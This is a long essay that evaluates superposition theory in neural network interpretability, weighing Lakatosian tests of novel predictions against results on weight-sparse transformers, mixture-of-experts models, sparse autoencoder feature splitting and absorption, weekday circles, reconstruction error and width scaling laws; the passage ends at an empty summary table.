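*Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) points out that when a neuron seems to respond to several concepts, the inputs that activate it may all contain the same word. A neuron that fires on river banks and savings banks could be detecting the word "bank" rather than mixing unrelated concepts.

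This shows that labeling neurons can't establish superposition, not that superposition is absent from language models. Shi and colleagues suggest a better test, which is to recover more features from a layer than it has dimensions. Neel Nanda distinguished superposition from neuron polysemanticity in his glossary of the field, but according to *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, many researchers and grantmakers still treated the two as the same thing.

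### A repair or a retreat?

Elhage and colleagues forecast in 2022 that researchers could remove superposition from a real network, and Bricken and colleagues later reported doing so. The forecast was wrong in also expecting that the resulting neurons would each respond to a single feature. In Lakatos's terms, that expectation belonged to the theory's protective belt of auxiliary assumptions, so dropping it left the hard core of central claims unchanged.

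His test is whether the revised version predicts anything new. One testable implication is that the same network should learn cleaner neurons from squared error than from cross-entropy. Another is that no amount of activation sparsity should make a language model fully monosemantic. But Jermyn's group had already obtained clean neurons with squared error, and the failure of sparse activations had prompted the revision. The new claim also follows from the arithmetic of cross-entropy and would be just as reasonable if nobody had proposed superposition. The revision ruled out one approach and left SAEs as the main alternative, but it produced no new fact that supports the theory.

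The researchers deserve some credit all the same. Few claims in the program were definite enough to fail, and they reported this failure themselves.

### Weight-sparse transformers

Two years later, a group at OpenAI tried again by limiting the connections between neurons. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand remained. A neuron with so few connections can't easily take part in many different computations.

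They wrote 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether a string should end with a single or a double quotation mark, and searched for the smallest part of the network, or circuit, that could do each one. These circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of circuits in dense models with the same overall loss. The quotation-mark circuit had 12 nodes and 9 connections. Deleting a circuit while leaving the rest of the network intact severely damaged performance on its task.

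The models were useful in much the way Elhage and colleagues had hoped. One circuit tracks how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal from opening brackets over all the preceding text. The researchers reasoned that a long list would dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. The model made this mistake, and so did similarly capable dense models. A later study, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights can be explained one at a time, far more than in dense models.

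Gao and colleagues estimate that their models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of comparable capability. They have trouble scaling these models beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they think such models are unlikely ever to match frontier models. This fits the "large performance cost" forecast in 2022, but losing superposition may account for only part of the inefficiency. Gao and colleagues also attribute it to dead neurons, a poor search over which weights to keep, and hardware that handles sparse calculations badly.

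The models are also not fully monosemantic. Concepts are still spread over several nodes that have other functions too, especially in harder tasks. Gao and colleagues suggest that a little superposition may be useful to any model, or that their models are too narrow. Bricken's argument about cross-entropy is a third possible explanation.

Weight-sparse transformers make the modest version of the forecast plausible again, that researchers could build an inefficient but much cleaner model to study. Calling this "non-viable" was too strong. The claim that architecture alone won't make a language model fully monosemantic still holds.

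### Mixture-of-experts models

*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) also predicted that mixture-of-experts models would have less superposition. In these models a small network, the router, sends each input to a few blocks of neurons, called experts, and leaves the others idle.

*Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson, 2025) tested the prediction by adding a router to the toy model. It compared a dense network, which had 20 dimensions for 100 features, with networks that divided the same 20 dimensions among 4, 10 or 20 experts. Features per dimension were highest in the dense network and fell as the number of experts rose. Because the total size stayed the same, extra neurons can't explain the drop.

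The dense network had a lower loss at every level of sparsity, although the gap narrowed as the number of experts grew. This comparison puts the networks with experts at a disadvantage because most of their dimensions are unused at any moment, whereas the 2022 argument was about models that use the same amount of computation. When Chaudhari and colleagues held the number of active dimensions constant in even smaller networks, adding experts reduced the average loss.

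They also found that with several experts, the sharp transitions disappeared, and features moved gradually between having their own dimension and sharing one. Those sharp transitions had encouraged Elhage and colleagues in 2022, but they were missing from the architecture the group had used as an example of how a competitive model might avoid superposition. Because these networks learn from squared error, we can't tell from them whether experts avoid the pooling that Bricken and colleagues described.

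That requires real language models. In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) compared experts with dense layers across 12 models, using 58 concepts such as parts of speech and elements of computer code. For each concept, they trained a simple classifier on only a few neurons. If one neuron is enough, the model probably has a neuron devoted to that concept. Experts often achieved near-perfect scores with a single neuron, while dense models scored lower. Scores were higher in models that use a smaller share of their experts at a time. OLMoE, which has 7 billion parameters but uses about 1 billion per token, scored higher than a dense 7-billion-parameter model from the same family.

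The method favors experts in two ways. Herbst and colleagues tested each expert only on tokens the router had sent to it, so the router had already done some of the sorting. They also reported the best result from any layer and any expert, which gave the mixture-of-experts models many more chances to include one good neuron. A neuron that detects a concept well may still respond to other things the test didn't cover. The researchers say some superposition probably remains, perhaps also between experts.

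Even so, the prediction has held up better than the rest of the architectural forecast. It was published three years before Chaudhari's test, it could have failed, and the comparisons at equal total size count against the simplest rival explanation. But the evidence for real models concerns polysemantic neurons, and polysemanticity is not quite the same thing as superposition, for the reason given in the October 2023 argument.

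An expert as a whole may have several specialties even where each of its neurons responds to a single feature. Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, used SAEs to find the 20 features that best predict when the router will choose a given expert, and sorted each model's features into about 50 groups by meaning. If an expert had a single specialty, its 20 features should all fall in one group, while random assignment would spread them over about 17. The average expert's features fell in 11.3 groups in OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in OLMoE.

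Lasy and colleagues explain this by analogy with superposition, saying that unrelated topics can share an expert without interfering because they rarely occur together. They also give an explanation that doesn't involve superposition. Training usually pushes the router to use all experts equally, so when a batch of text covers only a few topics, the router has to spread each topic over many experts.

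Herbst and colleagues had reached nearly the opposite conclusion about OLMoE, finding that a one-sentence description fits most of its experts well. But they wrote each description from the 20 passages in which the expert had its largest effect. Many neurons look monosemantic only at their strongest activations, and the same may be true of experts.

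## Findings that came first and were explained afterward

Dictionary learning also produced findings that nobody in the program had forecast. Larger dictionaries split broad features into narrower ones, many concepts that Sonnet clearly knew had no dictionary feature of their own, representations of the days of the week formed a circle, and SAEs left part of the activations unreconstructed. Researchers have since explained most of this, but an explanation supports the theory only if it already followed from the toy models or led to a new claim that could be proved wrong.

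### Feature splitting

Bricken and colleagues described feature splitting in 2023. Their 512-feature dictionary had one feature for base64, a code that writes computer data as strings of letters and digits. The 4,096-feature dictionary had three, and the 16,384-feature dictionary had many more. One of the three fired mostly on letters and another on digits. The researchers couldn't explain the third until they decoded the strings that activated it and found ordinary text. Features from one dictionary could also merge in the next, so the pattern wasn't a simple tree.

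"Towards Monosemanticity" conjectured that an unlimited dictionary would return an ideal set of "true features", many of them in tight clusters of similar directions. On this account, a small dictionary covers each cluster with one broad unit, and a larger one can separate the features in a cluster.

The toy theory gave no reason to expect such clusters and, if anything, suggested the opposite, because a network can hardly tell two independent features apart if their directions are nearly parallel. Bricken and colleagues explained the clusters by adding that different features can call for similar outputs, which the toy model had left out. For example, every feature that fires on a period should make a space and a capital letter more likely next. They wrote that the toy theory was "missing an important dimension of the problem". Anthropic's notes from May 2023 had mentioned that a dictionary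 might split a true feature, but only as a difficulty in choosing the dictionary's size.

Templeton and colleagues found splitting in Sonnet too. A San Francisco unit in their smallest dictionary became two units in the next and eleven in the largest. Anyone who knew the one-layer results could have expected this, even without a theory of superposition. The larger dictionaries also had units with no counterpart in the smallest, such as a group for earthquakes.

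### Finer features or artificial combinations?

A less favorable explanation of splitting is that the narrower features are artifacts of the sparsity penalty. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a network that represents three colors and three shapes. A dictionary with six units can have one for each color and one for each shape, and describes a blue square with two of them, while a dictionary with nine units can have one for every combination and needs only the "blue square" unit.

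The second dictionary has a lower SAE loss. Both dictionaries reconstruct the activations perfectly, so only the penalty differs. If the directions for "blue" and "square" have length 1 and are at right angles, the two separate units add 2λ to the penalty, where λ is its weight. The sum of the two directions has length √2, so the combined unit adds only about 1.41λ. Training therefore favors the combined units, even though the network represents color and shape separately and the three extra units contain no new information.

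Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found a related effect in dictionaries for real models while studying how Gemma 2 2B represents the first letter of a word. One SAE unit seemed to mean "starts with S", and in a sample prompt it fired on every such word except "short", where a unit specific to that word fired instead. The second unit's direction contained about a fifth as much of the "starts with S" component as the first unit's, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount. Switching it off damaged the model's ability to name the first letter far more than switching off any other unit. After the researchers removed the "starts with S" component from it, switching it off made no significant difference.

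They called this "feature absorption." Someone who looked only at the examples that activate the main unit would think it detects words starting with S and would not notice the exceptions. A unit used to detect deception could also have exceptions that go unnoticed.

To explain absorption, Chanin and colleagues trained a four-unit SAE on four artificial features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all of them. They then changed the data so that the second feature occurred only when the first was present, just as "short" always comes with "starts with S". The unit for the first feature then stopped activating whenever the second was present, and the unit for the second pointed along the sum of both directions. The arithmetic is the same as for the blue square, and they proved that absorption lowers the loss in this setting. They found absorption in every language model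 SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and it was more common in wider and sparser dictionaries.

This is a good explanation, and it implies that absorption should appear wherever a sparsity penalty is combined with hierarchical features. Chanin and colleagues checked this on two more language models and two more SAE designs. But the explanation should not be credited to superposition theory, because the four artificial features were at right angles in a 50-dimensional space and so were not in superposition.

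Leask and colleagues asked whether SAEs find "canonical" units, a set that is unique, complete and impossible to break down further. They first added units from larger dictionaries to smaller ones. Some improved the smaller dictionary's reconstructions, which showed that it had lacked some information. In one dictionary for GPT-2 with 1,536 units, 657 had no close match in a dictionary half the size. One of these responded to the phrase "make sure". Other units made the reconstructions worse unless the researchers removed the similar units already there, so these mostly repeated existing information in a different form. Some of them resembled several of the smaller dictionary's units at once, as the "blue square" unit would.

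They then trained a second SAE on the first SAE's directions to test whether those directions were themselves sparse sums. A direction for Albert Einstein broke down into parts that included science, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. With 2,304 parts, the second SAE explained about 55% of the variance in 49,152 directions. Given descriptions of a direction's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right direction from five options 73% of the time, while random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

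The Einstein result is weaker evidence for artificial combinations than it seems. If Einstein were a true feature of the model, its direction might still share components with those for other scientists and other Germans, because these features require similar outputs, as Bricken and colleagues had proposed. Absorption is harder to reconcile with their proposal, because a broad unit fails to fire on inputs that clearly fit it, and the researchers know which unit carries the missing part. Both explanations are probably right about some units, but neither gives researchers a reliable way to tell whether a particular one of the eleven San Francisco units matches a feature in Sonnet.

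### A prediction that broad features return

The idea of a definite set of features eventually led to a new prediction. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) assumed that every activation vector is exactly a sum of a few features from a fixed set, and that the features occur in varied enough combinations. They proved that any smaller dictionary that describes the activations exactly must use at least twice as many features for some inputs. They also proved that a dictionary too small to hold every feature should recover the most common ones if its sparsity is suitable.

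It follows that features in a small dictionary should persist in larger ones, and that dictionaries trained on different texts should share the features common in both texts. Most surprisingly, a broad feature may split into narrower ones and disappear as a dictionary grows, but it should return when the dictionary grows further, because there is then room for both the broad feature and the narrower ones.

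Peng and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 units on two embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector for uses such as search. About 70% of the features in SAEs with roughly 4,000 units had a match in every larger SAE. SAEs trained on different kinds of text shared 26 to 59% of their features. With a standard method that doesn't use sparsity, the overlap was usually zero and never more than 15%. The SAEs recovered every level of three hierarchies (word prefixes, geography and species) best at one of the two largest sizes, but some broad features disappeared and came back.

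This is much better than explaining splitting after the fact. The prediction follows from stated assumptions, and most researchers would have expected the opposite, since Chanin and colleagues had found more absorption in wider dictionaries. The result is also the best evidence so far that there is a definite set of features to find, at least in embedding models. But the predictions and the results appeared in the same paper, so outsiders can't check which came first, and requiring only "suitable" sparsity leaves the researchers some freedom. The formal conditions would also hold for features at right angles, so the results support the claim that activations are sparse sums of fixed directions more than the claim that those directions have to overlap.

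### How common must a concept be?

Templeton and colleagues checked how many concepts of a given kind had their own unit in Sonnet's dictionaries. For each concept, they gave Sonnet a phrase naming it, took the five units that fired most strongly at the end of the phrase, and had Sonnet describe what each unit responds to. A person then judged whether any description was specifically about the concept. Sonnet could list all the London boroughs and many of their streets, but only about 60% of the boroughs had a unit in the largest dictionary.

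How often a concept appeared in text explained much of whether it had its own unit. The researchers took 100 to 200 concepts each from chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, and counted how often their names appeared in text like the SAEs' training data. In all three dictionaries, a concept became more likely than not to have its own unit at a frequency slightly below 1/N, where N is the number of live units (those that sometimes fire).

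| Dictionary | Dead units | Live units | One divided by live units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 units | 2% | 1.0 million | Once in 1.0 million tokens |
| 4,194,304 units | 35% | 2.7 million | Once in 2.7 million tokens |
| 33,554,432 units | 65% | 11.7 million | Once in 11.7 million tokens |

A concept that appears once in 5 million tokens would therefore probably have a unit in the largest dictionary but not in the middle one. Including dead units in the count would put the largest dictionary's threshold at once in 34 million tokens, which is wrong by a factor of about three.

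The researchers extrapolated from this pattern that capturing a concept found only once in a billion tokens would require a dictionary with about a billion live units, about 85 times as many as they had. They also reasoned that the training data would have to grow in proportion if an SAE needs a fixed number of examples of each feature. Since training compute depends on the number of units multiplied by the amount of data, training would take about 85 × 85, or roughly 7,000, times as much compute.

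Nobody had derived this rule from superposition. The rule describes which features an SAE finds, and the toy theory covers only which features a network stores. Templeton and colleagues suggested the rule may be connected to Zipf's law, by which the nth most common item is about 1/n as frequent as the most common one. Under that law, if a dictionary with N live units learns the N most common concepts, the rarest of them is about 1/N as frequent as the most common.

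Zipf's law explains why the threshold falls in proportion to the number of units, but not why c should be close to 1. If every token expressed exactly one of 12 million concepts, the frequencies c, c/2, c/3 and so on would add up to 1, making c about 1/17. But a token can express several concepts at once, so c could be much higher.

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, later derived the order in which an SAE should learn features. In the simplest version of their model, leaving out a feature adds 1 to the loss each time the feature occurs, and including it adds only the sparsity penalty λ. Including a feature with frequency p therefore lowers the average loss by p(1 − λ), so the loss is lowest when the SAE's N units represent the N most common features, one per unit. They noted that this agrees with the Sonnet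 result, which they already knew. Their model assumes that different features occupy subspaces at right angles to each other, so this explanation doesn't depend on superposition either.

The rule still gave a numerical forecast, which is rare in this research program. Nobody appears to have tested it on another model. Related work supports only the general idea that SAEs miss rare concepts. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026), an SAE for an image model had no unit for birds with purple underparts, which were very rare in the images. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) proposes training specialized SAEs on a single subject because ordinary ones represent rare concepts poorly.

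A billion-unit dictionary would be very expensive, but the rule can also be tested on small ones. Leask and colleagues used GPT-2 dictionaries with 768 to 98,304 units. If nearly all of those units are live, the threshold should fall from about once in 800 tokens to once in 100,000, and checking this would mostly require counting words. A failed prediction would also be informative. If larger dictionaries use many of their units for combinations of common concepts, rare concepts should appear only in larger dictionaries than the rule predicts.

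Even a clear failure might not trouble believers in superposition. Templeton and colleagues pointed out that a concept without its own unit can still be present in the reconstruction as a combination of other units. For example, a unit for large cities that are not capitals and another for places in New York State would together pick out New York City. This is sensible, but it means a missing unit never shows that the model lacks the feature.

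### The days of the week

In the toy theory, each feature has a single direction. In May 2024, *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues) reported features that need at least two. A feature counted as multidimensional only if no rotation or shift could separate it into independent parts, or into parts that never occur together. This excluded pairs of simple features, such as latitude and longitude.

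Engels and colleagues grouped sparse autoencoder units with similar directions, reconstructed activations from one group at a time, and looked at the resulting shapes. In GPT-2, the days of the week, the months of the year and the years of the twentieth century each lay in order around a circle. Mistral 7B had circles for days and months. By altering these circles in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, they showed that the models use them in calendar arithmetic, for example to work out which month comes four months after another.

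Earlier work might have led someone to expect circles. Small networks trained on arithmetic that wraps around, as clock time does, had already learned them, and Bricken and colleagues had speculated about features that form continuous shapes. But the guess would have been an extrapolation, because nothing in the toy theory led to circles.

Engels and colleagues revised the superposition hypothesis to fit their results. In their version, an activation is a sum of low-dimensional features, each in its own subspace, and the subspaces are nearly at right angles to one another. Two months later, Chris Olah revised the definition of linearity in notes that Anthropic published. He said that the 2022 definition had mixed up two claims, that features are one-dimensional and that they behave linearly in the mathematical sense. He also admitted that the promised appendix on multidimensional features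 had never appeared.

Olah kept only the second claim. He redefined a linear representation as one that combines features by adding their vectors and represents a more intense feature with a longer vector. He thought this had always been the important part, because most interpretability research could continue much as before if features had several dimensions, but not if adding vectors stopped working. He was not confident that the definition would last, and he recommended Lakatos's *Proofs and Refutations* in defense of changing definitions.

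Dropping the requirement that features be one-dimensional only protected the theory from a counterexample, the weekday circle. The condition on intensity added a prediction. If lengthening a vector changes only how strongly a feature is present, then the vector's meaning has to depend on its angle. Moving straight outward from the center of the weekday circle should therefore never turn Monday into Tuesday.

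This could turn out to be false, and a later experiment bears on it. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) wrote sentences that expressed different levels of confidence about two days, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves." As the sentences became less certain, the activations stayed near the angle of one of the two days and moved toward the center, rather than partway around the circle from Monday to Tuesday. They were 21 to 27% closer to the center when the sentence gave both days equal weight than when it expressed certainty about one. Olah's definition suggests this result if a less certain Monday counts as a less intense one. But the researchers had not set out to test his definition, so nobody had agreed in advance on what "intense" would mean here.

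Olah's notes also contain a test of whether a shape is a single multidimensional feature. He wrote that if a model represented midnight on Tuesday as between Tuesday and Wednesday, that would be some evidence for a continuous feature rather than a collection of separate ones. Engels and colleagues had already found that phrases for early and late times shift the model's representation of a day slightly toward its neighbors.

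Gupta and colleagues saw the same shifts, but only of about 6 degrees at most, while neighboring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Adding "very rainy" moved the day by a similar amount. Almost all the information about clock time lay outside the plane of the circle. They then pushed the activation for a day halfway toward the next day and asked the model to complete sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". The predicted time changed by less than 0.02 hours. A push of the same size along a direction outside the circle's plane that separates early from late changed it by one to two hours.

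The days also formed seven separate clusters in ordinary web text once the researchers subtracted the effect of the surrounding words. Moving around the circle at an early layer barely changed the output near each day but changed it quickly between days. The best-known multidimensional feature therefore behaves more like seven states arranged in a circle, and Olah's criterion gives little reason to treat it as one continuous feature. Days are discrete to begin with, though, and Gupta and colleagues left continuous properties such as color for later work. They do not regard the circle as an accident, because other research suggests that correlations in the training data can produce such arrangements.

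### Manifolds and wasted units

By 2025, researchers were describing features of this kind as manifolds, smooth curves or surfaces that may pass through many dimensions. Michaud and colleagues worried that an SAE might use its units to cover common manifolds more and more finely while ignoring rare features. When they trained SAEs on points from a circle, the loss kept falling as they added units, up to several dozen, because each unit could cover a smaller arc.

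Whether this happens depends on two rates in their model. The ith most common feature has a frequency proportional to i^−(1+α), and the loss on a manifold covered by n units is proportional to n^−β. If β is smaller than α, covering manifolds reduces the loss more than finding new features does. In one simulation, where the most common feature was a manifold with a small β and all the others were ordinary, an SAE with 100 million units found only 3 million features.

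The researchers could not say whether real SAEs are in this position, because nobody knows α or β for a language model. If every feature is a manifold with the same β, their model implies that the frequency threshold is proportional to N^−(1+α) in the harmless case and N^−(1+β) in the wasteful one. Sonnet's threshold was roughly proportional to 1/N, which suggests that the smaller of α and β is close to zero, but not which one is smaller.

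Michaud and colleagues got a more hopeful result when they let the points vary in distance from the center as well as in angle. The SAEs then stopped dividing the manifold after a few units. Olah's definition implies this kind of variation, because every point on a manifold should be able to appear at different intensities. Together, the definition and the experiment suggest that manifolds in real models should not use up large numbers of SAE units. So the restatement did lead, indirectly, to a claim that researchers can check. Michaud and colleagues looked at how closely the directions of neighboring units match in real SAEs, but left the question open.

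### What SAEs fail to reconstruct

The SAEs' reconstructions missed as much as 35% of the variance in Sonnet's activations. The natural explanation was that the dictionaries were too small. In the July 2024 notes, Olah pointed out that Sonnet has information about small coffee shops in San Francisco, while the dictionaries had units for only some of the city's neighborhoods. If each neighborhood has at least a hundred such shops, streets and parks, there must be at least a hundred times as many features still to find. He called these features a kind of "dark matter" and thought the rarest might never be found.

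Larger dictionaries reconstructed activations better, and the improvement was predictable. Templeton and colleagues fitted curves to smaller training runs, found that the loss fell as a power of the computing budget, and used the curves to choose the number of training steps for the largest dictionary. The forecast worked, but it was purely an extrapolation from the smaller runs. Engineers forecast the loss of ordinary language models in the same way, without any theory of what the models represent.

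OpenAI researchers then found that a power law fitted their own results best if they added a constant, representing error that would remain however large the dictionary became. Rare features alone would not produce this remaining error, since a large enough dictionary would include them. The researchers speculated that activations also contain something denser than sparse features, such as noise.

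*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) studied the error vector, which is the activation minus its SAE reconstruction, using public SAEs for two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. A linear function of the activation predicted about half of the error vector, and often more than 90% of the variation in its size. This would be surprising if the error consisted of scattered rare features. Larger SAEs also mostly failed on the same tokens as smaller ones.

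This analysis divides the SAE's error into a part that a linear function can predict and a part that it can't. As dictionaries grew, the predictable part shrank. In the middle layers, the unpredictable part stayed roughly constant across a wide range of dictionary sizes, as long as the number of active units per token was about the same. The researchers inferred that undiscovered features were mainly in the predictable part, and checked this by training a new SAE on each part. The SAE trained on the unpredictable part reconstructed it less well than the other SAE reconstructed the predictable part, and its units were harder to interpret. The unpredictable part still raised the model's loss in proportion to its size.

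The inference did more than relabel the error, because it led to a claim that could have been false, but that claim describes how the theory falls short. If activations were only sparse sums of fixed directions, a good enough SAE with enough units should be able to reconstruct them. Some of the error could also arise because SAEs choose poorly which units to activate. Engels and his co-authors tested this by replacing the encoder's choice with a slower, more careful search, which reduced the unpredictable part of the error only slightly. Using the outputs of SAEs from earlier layers reduced it more.

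Another apparent anomaly resulted from the choice of comparison. Wes Gurnee reported in 2024 that replacing an activation with its SAE reconstruction harms a model's predictions more than a random change of the same size does, which seemed to mean that SAEs lose something especially important. The effect disappeared when later researchers used a more realistic comparison, moving the activation in the direction of the difference between two real activations. The constant part of the error is harder to explain. Defenders of the theory have to attribute it to the SAEs or add another term to the sum, and nothing in the toy model indicates what that term should be.

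## Toy-theory predictions later tested on large models

Evidence from SAEs is hard to interpret because a bad result can come from a flaw in either the theory or the SAE. Researchers can test a few consequences of the toy models more directly. Besides the forecast about mixture-of-experts models, these concern how fast loss falls as a model gets wider, how easily an attacker can fool the model, and what shapes its features form. The work on loss produced the theory's best numerical result, but nobody derived it until 2025, when the main facts it was meant to explain were already well known.

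### Why overlaps shrink with width

Larger language models predict text better. Jared Kaplan and colleagues showed in 2020 that loss, a measure of prediction error, falls as a power of the number of parameters. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind measured a similar relationship in their 2022 Chinchilla study. Developers rely on these scaling laws to plan training runs, but researchers still disagree about what causes them.

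In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) traced part of the scaling curve to interference. Their argument starts from geometry and concerns a model's width m, the number of dimensions in its internal vectors.

If a vector in m dimensions has length 1, the squares of its components add up to 1, by Pythagoras's theorem. If it points in a random direction, every component has the same average square, which must be 1/m. Each component is the vector's dot product, or overlap, with one of the axes, and any other direction could serve as that axis. The squared overlap between two random directions is therefore 1/m on average, and a typical overlap is about 1/√m, or roughly 0.03 in 1,000 dimensions.

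A trained network might be expected to arrange its vectors better than chance, but it has very little room to do so. Suppose it stores n features as vectors of length 1, and write all their dot products in a table with n rows and n columns. The diagonal entries are all 1, so the table's eigenvalues add up to n. At most m of them can differ from zero, because the vectors have only m dimensions. The sum of the squared eigenvalues equals the sum of all the squared entries, and it is smallest when the m eigenvalues are equal, at m × (n/m)² = n²/m. Subtracting the n diagonal entries and dividing by the n(n − 1) remaining ones gives

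average squared overlap ≥ (n − m) / (m(n − 1)).

When features greatly outnumber dimensions, the average squared overlap between feature vectors can't fall much below 1/m, where m is the number of dimensions, and vectors that spread out evenly will come close to that value. With 50,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, the lower limit is 0.00098, only 2% below the 0.00100 expected for random directions.

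### From overlap to loss

Liu and colleagues used nearly the same toy model as Elhage's group, but made some features more common than others. In both models, when only feature j is active, at strength 1 and with no bias, a positive overlap with another feature i adds (Wᵢ·Wⱼ)² to the squared error. This term is about 1/m, where m is the network's width. The number of features, n, stays fixed as m grows, so the total error from the n − 1 other features is also proportional to 1/m.

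A negative bias can remove much of this interference, but it has to be about as large as a typical overlap, 1/√m. It also lowers the active feature's output by about that much, so the squared error is again about 1/m. This part of the argument is heuristic because the researchers couldn't solve for the best weights and bias exactly.

They called this regime strong superposition. The network represents every feature, and its errors come from overlaps between features. In weak superposition, the network represents the most common features without overlap and ignores the rest, so its loss is proportional to the combined frequency of the ignored features. If the ith most common feature has a frequency proportional to 1/i^α, with α greater than 1, the loss falls roughly as 1/m^(α−1), where m is the number of dimensions.

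With α = 1.2, doubling the width cuts the loss by about 13% under weak superposition and by half under strong superposition. Weak superposition also gives a power law only if the feature frequencies follow one, whereas strong superposition gives roughly the same exponent for many kinds of data.

To compare the regimes on the same data, the researchers varied weight decay, a training setting that normally shrinks a network's weights. Ordinary weight decay removed the vectors for rare features, while a reversed version, which pushed every vector toward length 1, kept them. In networks with 10,240 features and widths from 8 to 1,024, the exponents in the strong regime were 1.01 ± 0.05, 1.0 ± 0.1 and 0.89 ± 0.05 for three very different frequency distributions.

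The rule does not hold when α is above about 1.5, where the exponent rises to roughly 2(α − 1). Only about m²/2 vectors can keep their overlaps uniformly small, so the network crowds the rarest features together, and in this range those crowded features seem to control the loss. The researchers found this pattern in their experiments and could explain its two extremes, but they could not derive the point of transition between them.

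### The test on language models

A language model's last layer, its head, contains one vector for each token in the vocabulary. The model scores each possible next token by taking the dot product of that token's vector with the model's final internal state. Researchers can read these vectors directly from the weights, without an SAE. Liu and colleagues treated each token as a feature and examined four families of open models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia), with roughly 100 million to 70 billion parameters.

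They first checked that the models were in the strong regime. Every token had a vector clearly longer than zero, and there were far more tokens than dimensions. This check could hardly have failed. A token with a zero vector would get the same score in every context, which would make it nearly useless. And 50,000 nonzero vectors can't all be at right angles in a few thousand dimensions.

The average squared overlap also fell roughly in proportion to 1/m, although the points were too noisy for the researchers to fit a line. This prediction was somewhat riskier, because clustered vectors would have overlapped more. But random vectors would show the same scaling, so the result shows little more than that the tokens are well spread out.

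The loss was a better test. The researchers measured it on four collections of text and fitted

L = C/m^a + L₀.

The paper used the same C and a throughout, but a separate L₀ for each combination of model family and text collection. The fitted exponent a was 0.91 ± 0.04. The paper also derives an exponent for Chinchilla. Chinchilla's published loss falls as the number of parameters to the power 0.35, and the number of parameters grows as width to the power 2.52, so the loss should fall as width to the power 0.35 × 2.52, or 0.88 ± 0.06. Both exponents are close to 1, but below it by about twice the stated error.

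Token frequencies follow a power law with α close to 1. For that α, the theory predicts that widening a model in the weak superposition regime would barely reduce its loss. If tokens are the right features, the observed exponent for loss against width clearly favors strong superposition. Defenders of other theories can reply that the features that matter are skills or facts, whose frequencies nobody has measured.

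Shi and colleagues point out that the analysis covers only the head. Liu and colleagues didn't measure interference in the middle layers, where SAE researchers look for concepts. The match in exponents makes interference a plausible cause of the loss, but it doesn't show that changing the interference would change the loss by the predicted amount.

### Separating width from depth

Larger models usually have more layers as well as wider ones, so a curve that seems to show the effect of width may partly show that of depth. Liu and colleagues recognized this and guessed that the two effects were similar in size in real models, which would leave the combined exponent near 1, but they had no theory of depth.

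*Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues, 2026) fitted separate terms for width, depth and the amount of training data to about 200 Chinchilla results. The width exponent was 0.98 ± 0.08. The depth exponent was much less certain, at 1.2 ± 0.3.

This is the best evidence for the theory of scaling. The predicted value of 1 was published in May 2025, and separating the two effects later moved the estimate closer to 1, though it could easily have moved it further away. But the Chinchilla data were already public, the formula had seven adjustable numbers, and the same research group made the prediction and tested it.

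The group's explanation of why loss falls with depth suggests a rival explanation of why it falls with width. They think most layers of a language model do similar work, so the layers' errors partly cancel when the model adds up their contributions. Averaging k independent errors divides the expected squared error by k, which gives a loss proportional to one over the depth. The same reasoning can apply to neurons. Liu, Liu and Gore cite an earlier model in which many parameters perform the same task with independent noise, and its loss also falls as 1/m, without superposition. They set that model aside because it applies mainly to networks with more capacity than the task needs. They may be right, but interference and averaging can both produce an exponent of 1, so the exponent alone can't show which is responsible.

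Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, have since argued that all current language models share the same fixed scaling exponents, whatever the details of their data. They predict exponents of 1 for width, 1 for depth and 1/3 for training time. The number of parameters is roughly proportional to the square of the width times the number of layers, so making a model 1% wider adds about twice as many parameters as making it 1% deeper. Their formulas therefore imply that, at the best shape for a given size, the loss from width should be twice the loss from depth. If developers also choose the best amount of training data, the losses due to limited training, width and depth should be in the ratio 3:2:1. Interference, the source of the width loss, would then account for a third of the loss that a larger training budget could remove.

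The fits provide weaker support than such a bold argument needs. Liu and Gore fixed the exponents in advance and adjusted only the coefficients, although they report that free exponents also work well. They concede that the Pythia models cover too narrow a range of sizes to reveal much about the effects of width and depth. In Farseer, another model family they used, width and depth grow in exact proportion, so no fit can separate their effects.

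### How much of this was new?

Scaling laws were well established before anyone connected them to superposition. Elhage's group built the toy model in 2022 to explain polysemantic neurons and didn't use any scaling exponents, so those exponents could in principle be use-novel evidence for the theory. But nobody derived the 1/m rule in 2022. Liu and colleagues adapted the model in 2025 to explain scaling.

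They also had to choose the regime. They reached strong superposition most reliably with reversed weight decay, which ordinary language models don't use, and they did not study why language models end up in the strong regime anyway. The regime therefore has to be determined from data, much as k was determined from the first experiment in the ten-value example. Once the regime is known, the theory can't be adjusted much, because the exponent has to be about 1 for ordinary feature frequencies.

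Applying the four-question test to each result separately gives a mixed picture.

| Result | Did it follow from the theory? | Did someone state it first? | Would rivals expect something else? | Could it have failed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
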